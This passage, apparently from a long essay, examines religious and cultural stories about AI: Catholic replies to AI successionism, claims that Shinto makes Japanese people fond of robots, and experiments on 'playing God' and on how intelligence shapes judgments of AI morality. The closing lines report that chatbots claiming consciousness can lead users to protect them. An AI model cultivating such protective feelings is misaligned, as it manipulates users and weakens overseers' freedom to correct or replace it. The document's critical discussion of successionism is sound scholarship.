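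The three readings of the image support this claim in different ways. If the image is reason, the claim is open to challenge, because a better reasoner might seem to have more of the image. If it is a relationship with God, people keep it regardless of what they build. The stewardship reading answers successionists most directly. Stewards look after something that belongs to someone else, so they can hire help, but they can't give away the property or appoint their own replacement. Sutton thinks humanity could hand over the world with pride, but on the Catholic view the world belongs to God, so humanity has no right to hand it over.

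This also answers the more modest proposal that virtuous AIs should govern while humans live on. The 2025 note assigns responsibility for decisions made with AI to human decision-makers (44), and a steward who lets someone else make every decision is no longer a steward. But if such AIs would govern much better than humans, and prevent wars and famines that human governments would cause, it would be hard to justify the principle to the victims of those wars and famines. A Catholic could say that people should then take the AIs' advice but still make the decisions themselves. That may well be the right policy, though if people always took the advice, it would be hard to say whether they or the AIs were in charge.

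### Can a fixed picture guide change?

The journalist Sigal Samuel, who reported on Faggella's symposium, is not a successionist, but she doubts that defending a fixed idea of the human is the right response to successionism. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, shares that doubt and calls this kind of humanism "naive". People have always changed themselves with tools, from writing to contraception, and will go on doing so, and they can't decide which changes to accept just by looking at what humans have been.

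The International Theological Commission offers a partial reply when it says that the search for human identity "is not a predefined matter to be applied deductively" (12), and that nobody enters life "already fully defined and perfect" (112). People form themselves through marriage, migration, new languages and new customs (113). This is close to Vallor's own view that humans have to keep making themselves.

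But the commission treats human nature as fixed, even though the course of a person's life is open. It says that "a specific form" defines human beings, and that the immortal soul supplies this form in each individual (62). The position is coherent, but Samuel and Vallor could fairly ask what it rules out. An artificial heart is presumably acceptable, and a brain implant that restores speech probably is too, but it is unclear whether one that doubles someone's memory would be. The commission asks for a balance between what is "technically possible" and what is "humanly sensible" (55). Few would disagree with that, but it is hard to apply.

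Vallor's objection is a good reason to want more guidance from the Church about enhancement, but it is much weaker against the claim that nothing should replace humanity. A doctor can know that killing the patient isn't a treatment without having a complete theory of health. Similarly, people can reject their own replacement while remaining unsure about memory implants, so the objection gives them no reason to accept being replaced.

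### Readers without the faith

The Vatican hopes to reach people beyond the Catholic Church (5) and calls human rights "an important point of convergence" with others (34). Its argument begins with the belief that God made humans in his image, so it may seem irrelevant to Faggella, who doesn't share that belief.

That hope is reasonable, because many people accept the conclusion without the premise. Hardly anyone, religious or not, thinks that a brilliant surgeon has more right to live than a man with severe brain damage. Anyone who thinks the two have an equal right to live already denies that ability determines worth, and ought to hesitate before agreeing that a more able machine has a better claim to the future. The commission also quotes a principle that requires no theology, which is to act so that the effects of one's actions are "compatible with the permanence of an authentically human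 life on earth" (58).

A successionist can still ask why all humans have this equal worth. Catholics can answer that God made humans in his image, but secular humanists need a different answer. If that answer is consciousness or the capacity to suffer, a machine might have that too. So a secular reader can accept the Church's conclusion that humans shouldn't be replaced, but will have more trouble accepting its certainty that AI is only a tool.

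### Protestants, Jews and Muslims

No single body speaks for Protestants, but in 2019 a group of American evangelicals issued a statement of principles that also starts from the image of God and denies that technology should ever have human worth or moral agency. It emphasizes dominion, or human rule over the earth, more than the Vatican does. Hefner's followers are more adventurous, and the Patheos article raises the question of whether humans, as created co-creators, might now create a co-creator of their own.

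Jews and Catholics share the verse about God making humans in his image, but Judaism has no equivalent of an encyclical. Rabbis tend to argue from cases, as Zvi Ashkenazi did with the golem, and such a ruling doesn't commit anyone to a theory of the human person.

The Quran doesn't say that God made humans in his image. A well-known saying of Muhammad says this of Adam, but Muslim scholars, wary of likening God to anything, have long disagreed about what it means. Muslim writers on AI more often begin with the Quran's description of the human being as God's *khalifa*, or deputy on earth, which is close to von Rad's reading of Genesis.

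These differences haven't prevented practical agreement. In January 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders went to the Vatican to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short list of principles such as transparency and impartiality. Microsoft and IBM had signed it three years earlier, and signing didn't require them to take a position on the image of God.

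## Robots in Japan and the claim that religion shapes attitudes

Japan's two main religions, Shinto and Buddhism, don't teach that one God created humans in his image. Many writers believe this is why the Japanese like robots, while people in historically Christian countries fear them. In MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, Joi Ito quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the robot hero Astro Boy. Tezuka said the Japanese don't separate humans from the world around them, so "we accept robots easily" along with the insects and the rocks.

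One claim is that the Japanese are unusually friendly to robots, and another is that their religion makes them so.

### Spirits, creators and bodies

The best-known scholarly version of the idea is in Geraci's *Spiritual robots* (2006). He starts with kami, the sacred power that, in Shinto, is present in trees, rocks, rivers, people and the things people make. He argues that if a robot can have kami, it belongs to the same sacred world as its makers. He concludes that robots are "natural partners to human beings", in a passage that Gygi quotes and criticises in *Robot Companions*.

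The argument also depends on how separate the creator is from what it creates. In Genesis, God is outside the world and gives his image only to humans, so someone who builds a humanlike machine may seem to be taking God's place. Shinto and Buddhism have no such creator whose place an engineer could take. Makoto Nishimura, who built a golden automaton in 1928, reasoned that if humans are nature's children, the artificial humans they make are "nature's grandchildren".

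According to the last part of the argument, researchers who share the outlook of Apocalyptic AI, in which the body is a burden on the mind, will hope for minds that run in computers. People who find the sacred in the present world have more reason to want a machine with a body that can live beside them. On this account, Americans pursue disembodied intelligence and the Japanese build humanoid robots.

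Geraci (2010) reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that when robots were new to Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rites for them and workers brought flowers. Nishimura's automaton looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it. Geraci says that few if any Japanese people would call themselves Shintoists, but he thinks religious ideas survive as habits that people don't recognise as religious. That is plausible, but it makes his claim that religion shapes attitudes to robots hard to test, because a Japanese engineer who denies having any religion wouldn't be evidence against it.

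The part about bodies is the weakest. In its 2025 note on AI, the Vatican holds that soul and body form a single nature, and Christians have traditionally hoped for the resurrection of the body. Buddhists teach that the body is impermanent and that people suffer by clinging to it. The engineering doesn't divide neatly by country either. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason but had no bodies. Tesla, an American company, is developing humanoid robots.

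### The Buddha in the robot

The roboticist Masahiro Mori is probably the most popular example of the religious explanation. In *The Buddha in the Robot*, he wrote that robots "have the Buddha-nature within them", meaning the potential to become a buddha. Geraci warns against reading too much into this. Mori thinks everything has the Buddha-nature, including rocks and landmines, so it is no special reason to welcome robots. He has also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

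Buddhism probably did not lead Mori to robots, either. According to an interviewer's account republished from Japan Focus, he became intensely interested in Buddhism only after founding a think tank in 1970, when he was already working on robots. That same year Mori, who found the Buddha in robots, also proposed a leading theory of why people find humanlike ones disturbing, now called the uncanny valley. He suggested that machines seem more familiar as they become more humanlike, until they are so nearly human that they seem eerie.

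Astro Boy, who first appeared in the early 1950s, is a better example of a friendly robot. Dr Tenma builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him. A kinder scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, becomes his mentor, and Astro Boy grows into a hero who fights crime.

The story begins much like *Frankenstein*, but somebody cares for the abandoned being, and it turns out well. Readers don't need to believe in kami to accept that moral. But Tezuka also wrote *Metropolis* (1949), in which an artificial being leads robots in a revolt against humans.

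### Do the Japanese like robots more?

Researchers began to test the stereotype in the 2000s. For *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) gave a questionnaire to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. Its 14 items covered interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions in dealing with them. To the researchers' surprise, the Japanese were more worried than the others about robots' influence on society, and no more positive on the other two subjects.

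That sample was tiny. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, then surveyed 467 people from seven countries. About half came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a more negative attitude:

| Country | People | Interacting with robots | Influence on society | Emotions |
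|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Bartneck and colleagues stress that the Japanese were the most negative about emotions, but only the difference from Germany was statistically significant. On interacting with robots, the Japanese were clearly more positive than the Germans and the Chinese, and about level with the Americans and the British. Recruitment may partly explain even that result, because Aibo fans were more positive than other people and made up 60 percent of the Japanese sample but only 38 percent of the German one. A simple religious explanation does not fit the results well, since the United States was the most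 positive country on interaction and Mexico the least, and both are mostly Christian. However, the study included only 21 Mexicans, which is too few to rely on.

*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. They were recruited by emailing random samples of university staff, to avoid over-representing robot fans. Since 95 percent of the Japanese group were men, the fairest comparison is between the men. Both groups of men preferred people to robots, the Japanese slightly less strongly. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23.

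People may tell a questionnaire what they think they ought to say, so MacDorman and colleagues also used an implicit association test, in which participants sort pictures and words as fast as they can with two keys. Someone who is quicker when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones presumably associates robots with unpleasantness. Both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, and by the same margin. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, though the Americans did so more strongly. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that this could be because so much of the funding for American robotics comes from defence, an explanation that doesn't depend on religion.

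*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) later compared Dutch and Japanese people in two online experiments and found much the same. The Japanese were a little more positive about artificial agents on the questionnaire, but the overall difference was borderline significant in one experiment and not significant in the other. The implicit test found a slight preference for humans in both countries and no difference between the countries. Well over half of the Japanese recruits didn't finish, so even the small difference on the questionnaire is uncertain.

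Surveys about AI are much larger than those about robots, though AI is a different technology. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The lowest figure was 16 percent, in South Korea, where Christians outnumber Buddhists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys, finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in Europe and North America. Southeast Asia includes mostly Muslim Indonesia and mostly Buddhist Thailand.

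Attitudes do differ between countries, and the most worried countries on Pew's list are all historically Christian. But a belief in spirits in objects doesn't explain the pattern well. Wealth, recent economic growth and trust in government also vary, and national averages can't separate these factors from religion.

### How the friendly robot became a tradition

Even if the Japanese aren't especially fond of robots, by 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. MacDorman and colleagues give mostly practical reasons why Japan built so many. Japanese companies tended to retrain workers whose jobs went to robots, while American companies more often dismissed them, so Japanese workers had less to fear. Japan also trained a great many engineers, who then looked for new uses for their skills. And as the population aged, some planners preferred robots to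 a large number of foreign care workers.

MacDorman and colleagues mention roboticists who often cited Shinto animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, as a reason Japan accepts robots. But none of these roboticists admitted to believing in it. They were explaining the attitudes of other Japanese people, much as Western scholars do.

Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, argues that the link between robots and Japanese tradition is partly an "invented tradition", a recent idea that people present as an old one. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, 22 million visitors could see about a hundred robots cleaning, giving directions and minding children. This suited the economy ministry, which wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry. The organisers put *karakuri*, clockwork dolls from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, at the entrance to the robot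 pavilion as the robots' ancestors. But the dolls had been fairly obscure until the 1960s, when people revived them to answer the charge that Japan's technology came from abroad. In the 1930s, popular pictures showed robots as threatening foreign machines.

Paro is a robot seal that comforts old people. Its designer described it to Šabanović as a continuation of the crafts of his home town, Nanto. Each seal comes with a birth certificate in the style of a Japanese family register. The factory stands on the site of an old silk mill, and the town's silk museum has a Paro on display. These links to tradition are a way of making a new product feel familiar, though not a dishonest one.

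Innovation 25, a government plan that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced in 2007, promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology, according to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010). The plan was supposed to help preserve the traditional extended family. Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist quoted by The Japan Society, calls this "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism". A July 2026 conference talk, *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics*, traces the rhetoric to nationalist writing of the early 1980s and argues that policymakers used it to avoid social reform.

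Gygi adds that the picture of ancient Shinto in these accounts is largely modern. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and its image as a gentle religion of nature owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. He also points out that, by Geraci's own account, factories stopped holding the robot ceremonies once robots had become common. If the ceremonies expressed a belief that robots are sacred, one would expect them to continue as the number of robots grew.

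Gygi accepts that objects can seem alive in Japan, but he thinks people have to do something to bring this about. A Buddhist statue becomes a real presence of the Buddha only after a ceremony that opens its eyes. Even then, nobody expects it to move. In a story set in 1082, a statue steps down from its altar to join the priest Eikan as he walks around it, and Eikan is so astonished that he stops. He would have been less surprised if he had thought that all objects were alive.

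This history convincingly explains where the story came from, but it doesn't prove that religion has no influence. Officials who want to sell robots as traditional have to use traditions that their audience recognises, and the same campaign would probably have failed in Texas. Robots can also influence religion. Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto, has a robot preacher called Mindar, modelled on the Buddhist deity of mercy. *Can Spiritual Needs Be Met by Robots?* (Robison-Greene, 2020) reports the hope that Mindar will help revive a declining faith. There is also little evidence that official promotion made the Japanese love robots, since the surveys hardly show that they do.

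### Machines as relatives

Some writers look beyond Japan for stories in which a powerful non-human being is neither a servant nor a rebel. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) finds them in Islamic, Confucian, African and Indigenous American thought, and argues that the fear of AI as a dangerous new species is far from universal. That is surely right, but one of the examples, the Dajjal, is weak, because Muslims traditionally regard the coming of this false messiah as a terrible trial. Younas also covers "many Indigenous American and African cosmologies" in a couple of sentences, though they belong to thousands of peoples whose beliefs differ greatly.

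Writers on Japan make the same mistake when they let one story represent a whole culture. Tezuka wrote about both a robot hero and a robot revolt, and Western writers produced both the revolt in *R.U.R.* and Asimov's obedient robots. With such a range of stories, a writer can pick a friendly one from one culture and a frightening one from another, then attribute the difference to religion.

*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, is more careful. It discusses particular peoples, mainly Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota. Lewis and his co-authors hold that knowledge comes from particular places. They ask how people might bring AI into their circle of relationships, and treat it as neither a mere tool nor a slave.

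The Hawaiian part draws on the story of Hāloa, in which the first taro plant grew from the body of a stillborn child whose younger brother became an ancestor of the Hawaiian people. People therefore look after taro as an elder relative, and it feeds them. In the Lakota part, stones can be ancestors and can want to help people. This bears on AI because computers contain metals and minerals from the earth, so how people treat the land is part of how they treat the machine. According to the Cree part, Plains Cree divides things into animate and inanimate, and some toys count as animate only while a child is playing with them. Grammar is weak evidence of belief, since French speakers don't think tables are female just because the word for table is feminine. But the example shows that people can sort things by their relationships as well as by what they contain.

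Kinship adds to the ways people can think about AI. A relative differs from the owner, parent, rival and ancestor of the older stories because relatives owe each other something even when neither made the other. But calling a machine kin won't make it behave well, and it doesn't show what that particular machine needs. Someone who counts stones as kin has a reason to treat a computer with respect, but would still have to find out whether the computer can suffer, which most people assume a stone can't.

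## Whether these stories change what people think

Comparing Japan with America is a poor way to find out whether a story affects people, because the countries differ in many other ways. Psychologists can instead compare individuals, or run experiments that randomly assign people to read different texts. They have done a fair amount of this research on attitudes to science and AI, but much less on the stories themselves.

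### What people mean by playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, adapt the science writer Philip Ball's broad definition of playing God as assuming powers "beyond our station or our ability to control". This definition covers two objections to making a mind. Better engineering would remove the objection that people can't control what they make, but not the objection that making a mind is above humanity's station, which applies however well the mind turns out.

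Writers on AI also use the phrase "playing God" loosely. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) begins with people talking to AI instead of to other people, which isn't much like creating life.

Waytz and Young ran seven studies with Americans recruited online to measure how much people object to playing God and what correlates with that objection. In the first, 164 people considered 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans. Half rated how much each one amounted to playing God, and the other half rated how morally acceptable it was. The second group tended to find a procedure less acceptable the more the first group saw it as playing God, with a correlation of −0.50, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match. In the second study, 365 people gave both ratings for four technologies. The correlations were −0.45 for genetically modified food, −0.43 for childhood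 vaccines, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because "playing God" is an insult. Someone who already dislikes vaccines will probably agree that vaccination is playing God. Waytz and Young concede that people may use the phrase to justify a judgment they have already made.

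### Thirty cents for stem cells

To measure the aversion, Waytz and Young wrote seven statements, including "playing God is morally wrong" and "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". Participants rated their agreement with each from 1 to 6, and their score was the average rating.

In the third study, 304 people decided how to fund government agencies. Those with higher scores gave less to the National Science Foundation (standardised coefficient −0.30), which pays for much of America's basic research. They gave more to the Department of Defense and the federal prisons, so they didn't simply disapprove of every agency.

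The next two studies used small amounts of real money. In one, 275 people could divide a 30-cent bonus among themselves, a charity for stem cell research and a charity against gun violence. Just over half kept all of it. People with higher scores gave less to stem cell research, but the scores explained less than 2 percent of the variation in donations (a coefficient of −0.13). The statistical significance of this result also depended on whether the analysis included 11 people who made unusually large donations.

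In the other, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. One promotes genetically modified "golden rice", which the instructions described as the better solution. People with higher scores still leaned towards the other charity, again with a coefficient of −0.13. That result was no longer significant after Waytz and Young adjusted for religion and politics.

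### What the experiments varied

All of this evidence is correlational. The only thing Waytz and Young varied themselves was how new or familiar an intervention seemed, and they did so only in their last experiments.

The researchers gave 494 people descriptions of two ways to manipulate cells in the human body, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On seven-point scales, participants rated the new one slightly higher for playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and slightly lower for acceptability (5.08 against 5.26). In a follow-up with 903 people, the same pattern appeared for science but not for law, where participants preferred a new way of sentencing drug offenders to the old one. So people don't dislike everything new, but they may still be applying ordinary caution, because a new treatment can have undiscovered side effects and damage to cells is harder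 to undo than a court sentence.

In the last study, participants wrote about a time they had played God, a time someone they knew had done so, or a time they had made a meal, and then rated the 19 procedures from the first study. The two groups that wrote about playing God found the procedures more acceptable, with average ratings of 4.06 and 4.04, against 3.82 for the group that wrote about a meal. Examples of playing God included killing some garden insects and sparing others, giving birth, and running a small business.

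Waytz and Young take this as evidence that the aversion influences moral judgment, because playing God became more familiar and people minded it less. That is plausible, but the groups may not have been comparable. They excluded people who said they couldn't complete the writing task, leaving 318 in the cooking group and 217 and 208 in the other two. Anyone can remember making a meal, but the people who can easily remember playing God may be those who don't much mind it. Waytz and Young checked and concluded that the imbalance doesn't explain the result.

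The article opens with *Frankenstein*, but none of the participants had to read it. If the last result holds up, people who mention playing God to turn others against AI may have the opposite effect, since the reminder seems to have made people more tolerant.

### Religious people and AI

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys on religion and attitudes to AI. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. In the second survey, 411 religious Americans said how far they saw AI as a threat, and the more religious again had more negative attitudes.

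The American survey also tested three mediators, or intermediate steps that might explain the link: moral progressivism, belief that God created humans in his image, and aversion to playing God. The study's summary suggests that social identity and "moral attitudes toward interfering with nature" may shape the relationship. The second fits aversion to playing God. The summary doesn't identify belief in the image of God as a factor, which counts somewhat against the idea that Genesis is what makes believers wary of AI.

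That doesn't rule out an influence, though. Most religious Americans presumably believe that God made humans in his image, and a belief that nearly everyone in a sample shares can't explain why some of them worry more than others. A sample that included atheists would be a fairer test. A survey taken at one time also can't establish which attitude came first.

The link between religiosity and attitudes to AI doesn't always run in the same direction. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* reports that more religious students in Poland and the United Kingdom are more willing to trust AI. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, points to the popularity of religious chatbots and suggests that resistance and openness to AI can coexist among believers. That makes sense, since someone might ask a chatbot about a Bible verse and still be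 horrified by the idea of a conscious machine.

Researchers can't assign people to a religion, so some experiments prompt them to think about God instead. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight experiments with 2,462 people in which thinking about God made participants more willing to consider AI's recommendations, on matters from food to dental procedures. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments and found almost no effect. The entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, gives correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments,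 so those results might still be right, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

In a related experiment, reported in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, people listed reasons for or against believing in God. Those who listed reasons against saw less of a mind in a robot afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether religion made the difference or whether arguing against any common belief would have had the same effect.

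AI could also be influencing religion. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that the spread of robots and AI is one reason religion has declined. If they are right, any link between being religious and distrusting AI could come partly from people becoming less religious after using AI a lot.

### Crossing boundaries

A national survey gives a better idea of how common the worries in creation stories are. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin report *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. The table gives the percentages who agreed at least somewhat with each statement, took neither side, or disagreed at least somewhat. The first four statements are about using AI in science and technology.

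| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4 | 21.7 | 18.9 |
| It will make it too hard to say what is human | 64.4 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| It will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't | 39.7 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| It will let humanity push beyond its current limits | 65.9 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9 | 24.9 | 46.2 |
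| Creating AI is wrong, whatever the benefits | 26.5 | 24.0 | 49.5 |
| Given the benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible | 35.6 | 30.6 | 33.8 |

Most Americans expect AI to cross forbidden boundaries, but only about a quarter think creating AI is wrong. At least 32 percent of the sample must therefore have agreed that AI will cross these boundaries without agreeing that creating it is wrong. They may think the benefits are worth it, or that people can avoid the uses that would cross the boundaries.

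The question about losing the line between human and machine doesn't mention what makes humans special, and someone who has been fooled by a fake video has a good reason to agree with it. The fear may therefore not be a secular version of belief in the image of God. The boundaries in the first statement could likewise be about privacy or jobs. The statement about controlling nature is closer to the idea of playing God, and it got much less agreement.

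A minority do seem to object to AI on principle. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants didn't oppose the four uses of AI it covered, but most of those who did said they would remain opposed even if AI proved beneficial. People aren't always good at predicting what would change their minds, but this answer is what one would expect from someone who thinks humans overstep their place by making AI.

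### A smarter machine seems kinder

In stories about superior successors to humanity, the successors are often morally better than people as well as cleverer. Samuel Butler expected his machines to be free of greed and guilt. Many AI safety researchers instead accept the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. If so, knowing how intelligent an AI is doesn't help predict whether it will be kind.

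Most people seem to expect more intelligent beings to be more moral. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British. In one, people read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI very high or very low in intelligence. Participants expected the intelligent versions to be more moral. In another, Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, while a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. Participants thought both had become more moral, but the effect was bigger for the AI.

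This would be reasonable if people only meant that a cleverer machine understands moral rules better. So Myers and Everett separated moral competence, which includes knowing the rules and predicting harm, from moral motivation, which means wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants still expected the boost in intelligence to make OmegaAI more motivated to do good, by about one standard deviation. This is a large effect, nearly twice the increase for Tom.

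Participants knew little about the machine beyond its intelligence, so they had to guess whether it would be fair. But in the last study they could answer that its motivation would stay the same, and on average they still expected it to improve. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the guess may be roughly right for current AI, since more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a future developer might skip.

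In the pilot study that comes closest to testing a story about AI's future, 331 people read either an optimistic or a pessimistic expert account of how intelligent AI would become. The optimistic group expected AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Richard Sutton's account of AI as the next stage of the universe might therefore benefit somewhat from people's tendency to expect more intelligent AI to be more moral, but it might not make them feel safe.

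Even people who thought a machine was more moral than they are wouldn't necessarily think it should replace them. Myers and Everett didn't ask about replacement, and most people know someone more virtuous than they are without feeling any duty to give that person what they own.

### Killer robots

Few experiments deal with fiction directly. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe one in Good Authority. Activists who want a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting films such as *The Terminator* to scare the public. Young and Carpenter tested this claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

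Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons, and the label made no significant difference to their opposition. Half the sample also answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, and then gave their views on the weapons. The other half gave their views first. Being reminded of science fiction made no significant difference either.

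In one survey, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. The order of the questions was random, so being reminded of the films may have affected their answers. But this effect appeared only in a subgroup, which makes it more likely to be a fluke. Nobody was assigned to watch the films, so fans may also differ from other people in many other ways. Other surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more supportive of AI, so there is no simple rule that robot films make people afraid of robots.

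Young and Carpenter conclude that the public's fear of these weapons probably comes more from the weapons themselves than from the films. That may be right, but their experiment can't establish it. It tested the effects of a label and a reminder on people who, like nearly every adult in America, had already absorbed decades of stories about murderous machines. If those stories had already shaped everyone's views, one more mention would make little difference.

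A story can also affect policy without changing public opinion. A name like "killer robots" might attract journalists or recruit volunteers even if it doesn't change anyone's answers in a survey. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, therefore studied the campaign itself, interviewing its leaders and attending its main events. A large majority can also dislike something without any law following. Even if a creation story reliably moved people half a point on a questionnaire, somebody would still have to turn that shift into a vote in a legislature.

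### A tool, a child and an heir

Researchers can't tell which stories people know or take seriously from whether they are religious. A Catholic may never have thought about Babel, and many atheists know *Frankenstein* well. To find out how a story affects what people think, researchers have to vary the story and keep everything else the same.

A good experiment could begin with a short list of facts about an imaginary AI. It does nearly all intellectual work better than people, it learned from human writing, it could keep running for thousands of years without help, and its engineers don't know whether it is conscious. One group would read only the list. Three other groups would each read the same facts told as a different story, about a tool that people made to use, a child that people brought up, or an heir that will carry on what people began. Several writers should each write a version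 of every story, so that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one version.

The study should measure how much people value human survival, which isn't the same as how much they like AI. Participants could choose between a future in which a modest human population lives on and one in which humans have peacefully died out and the AI has built a flourishing civilisation. The researchers would then make the AI's civilisation better or worse until the participant switched. The better it has to be before someone chooses it, the more they value human survival, and someone who never chooses it values survival very highly. Since nothing is at stake in a hypothetical choice, participants could also divide real money, preferably more than 30 cents, between a charity that works to prevent human extinction and an ordinary one.

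The main difficulty is ensuring that readers believe the same facts whichever story they read. "Child" suggests that the machine has feelings, and "heir" suggests that somebody is about to die. So the researchers would also have to ask what people believe about the machine's consciousness, its kindness and the fate of humanity. If the child story makes readers value human survival less only when they come to think that the machine is conscious, it has changed their view of the machine and perhaps not their values. That would still be worth knowing, because it would mean the story had led them to accept a factual claim without evidence.

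The sample would have to be large. If a story had about the same effect as Waytz and Young's writing task, a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For an effect half that size, they would need about 1,600 per group. They should also question people again a month later, since a short-lived change in opinion won't influence much.

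Even if the experiment clearly found no effect, that result would apply only to a few minutes' reading, not to a story someone has heard since childhood. The experiment would also be worth repeating with people who work at AI companies. There are far fewer of them, but their opinions have more influence on what gets built, and some already tell their own story about it.

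## Why people who build AI tell creation stories

Most people who build AI don't talk about gods or successors. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people there said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. But some builders tell creation stories often and with great conviction, and outsiders have tried to explain why. Helmreich suggested that men in artificial life research enjoyed fathering life without mothers. Other writers point to guilt, money, authority or the fear of death. The builders may also have found the arguments convincing.

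### Five tensions

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gives the most detailed psychological account in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. He treats ideas as "memes", which people pick up, alter and pass on. He borrows from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two beliefs that lead to contradictory predictions also produce an error, which people feel as the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that relieves a widely shared discomfort can spread even if it is false.

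Kulveit lists five sources of discomfort about AI:

1. Most builders know the argument that humans may not stay in control of much more powerful minds. They speed up the work anyway, and hardly anyone wants to be the villain.
2. It is sad to think that machines will make human skill and achievement matter less.
3. A catastrophe that leaves the future without anything of value is dreadful to think about.
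4. People want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to welcome whatever looks inevitable.
5. Technology has generally made life better for centuries, and warnings about AI clash with that experience.

A story could relieve all five if it made the builders heroes, put history on their side and gave the future a happy ending. A story of succession does this by presenting an engineer who might be helping to end humanity as the parent of something greater, and the end of human importance as a birth. Kulveit thinks builders more often tell themselves that good people should develop AI first, that they have to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk is low.

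Nobody has to invent the story from scratch, because people can assemble it from ideas already in circulation. Kulveit sorts these into four groups:

- Some ideas run humanity down. Daniel Faggella has written online that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on earth, and guilt about the environment can turn into a feeling that humans deserve to be replaced.
- Others raise the standing of the successor, such as the charge of speciesism or the claim that AIs are our children.
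- Others make the outcome look like fate. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it.
- The last group celebrates strength. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen adapts a passage by Filippo Marinetti, who wrote the manifesto of Italian Futurism and co-wrote the Fascist one.

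Kulveit adds that chatbots may now spread some of these ideas themselves. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can lead a user to protect it, although AI companies usually train their products to seem harmless and content.

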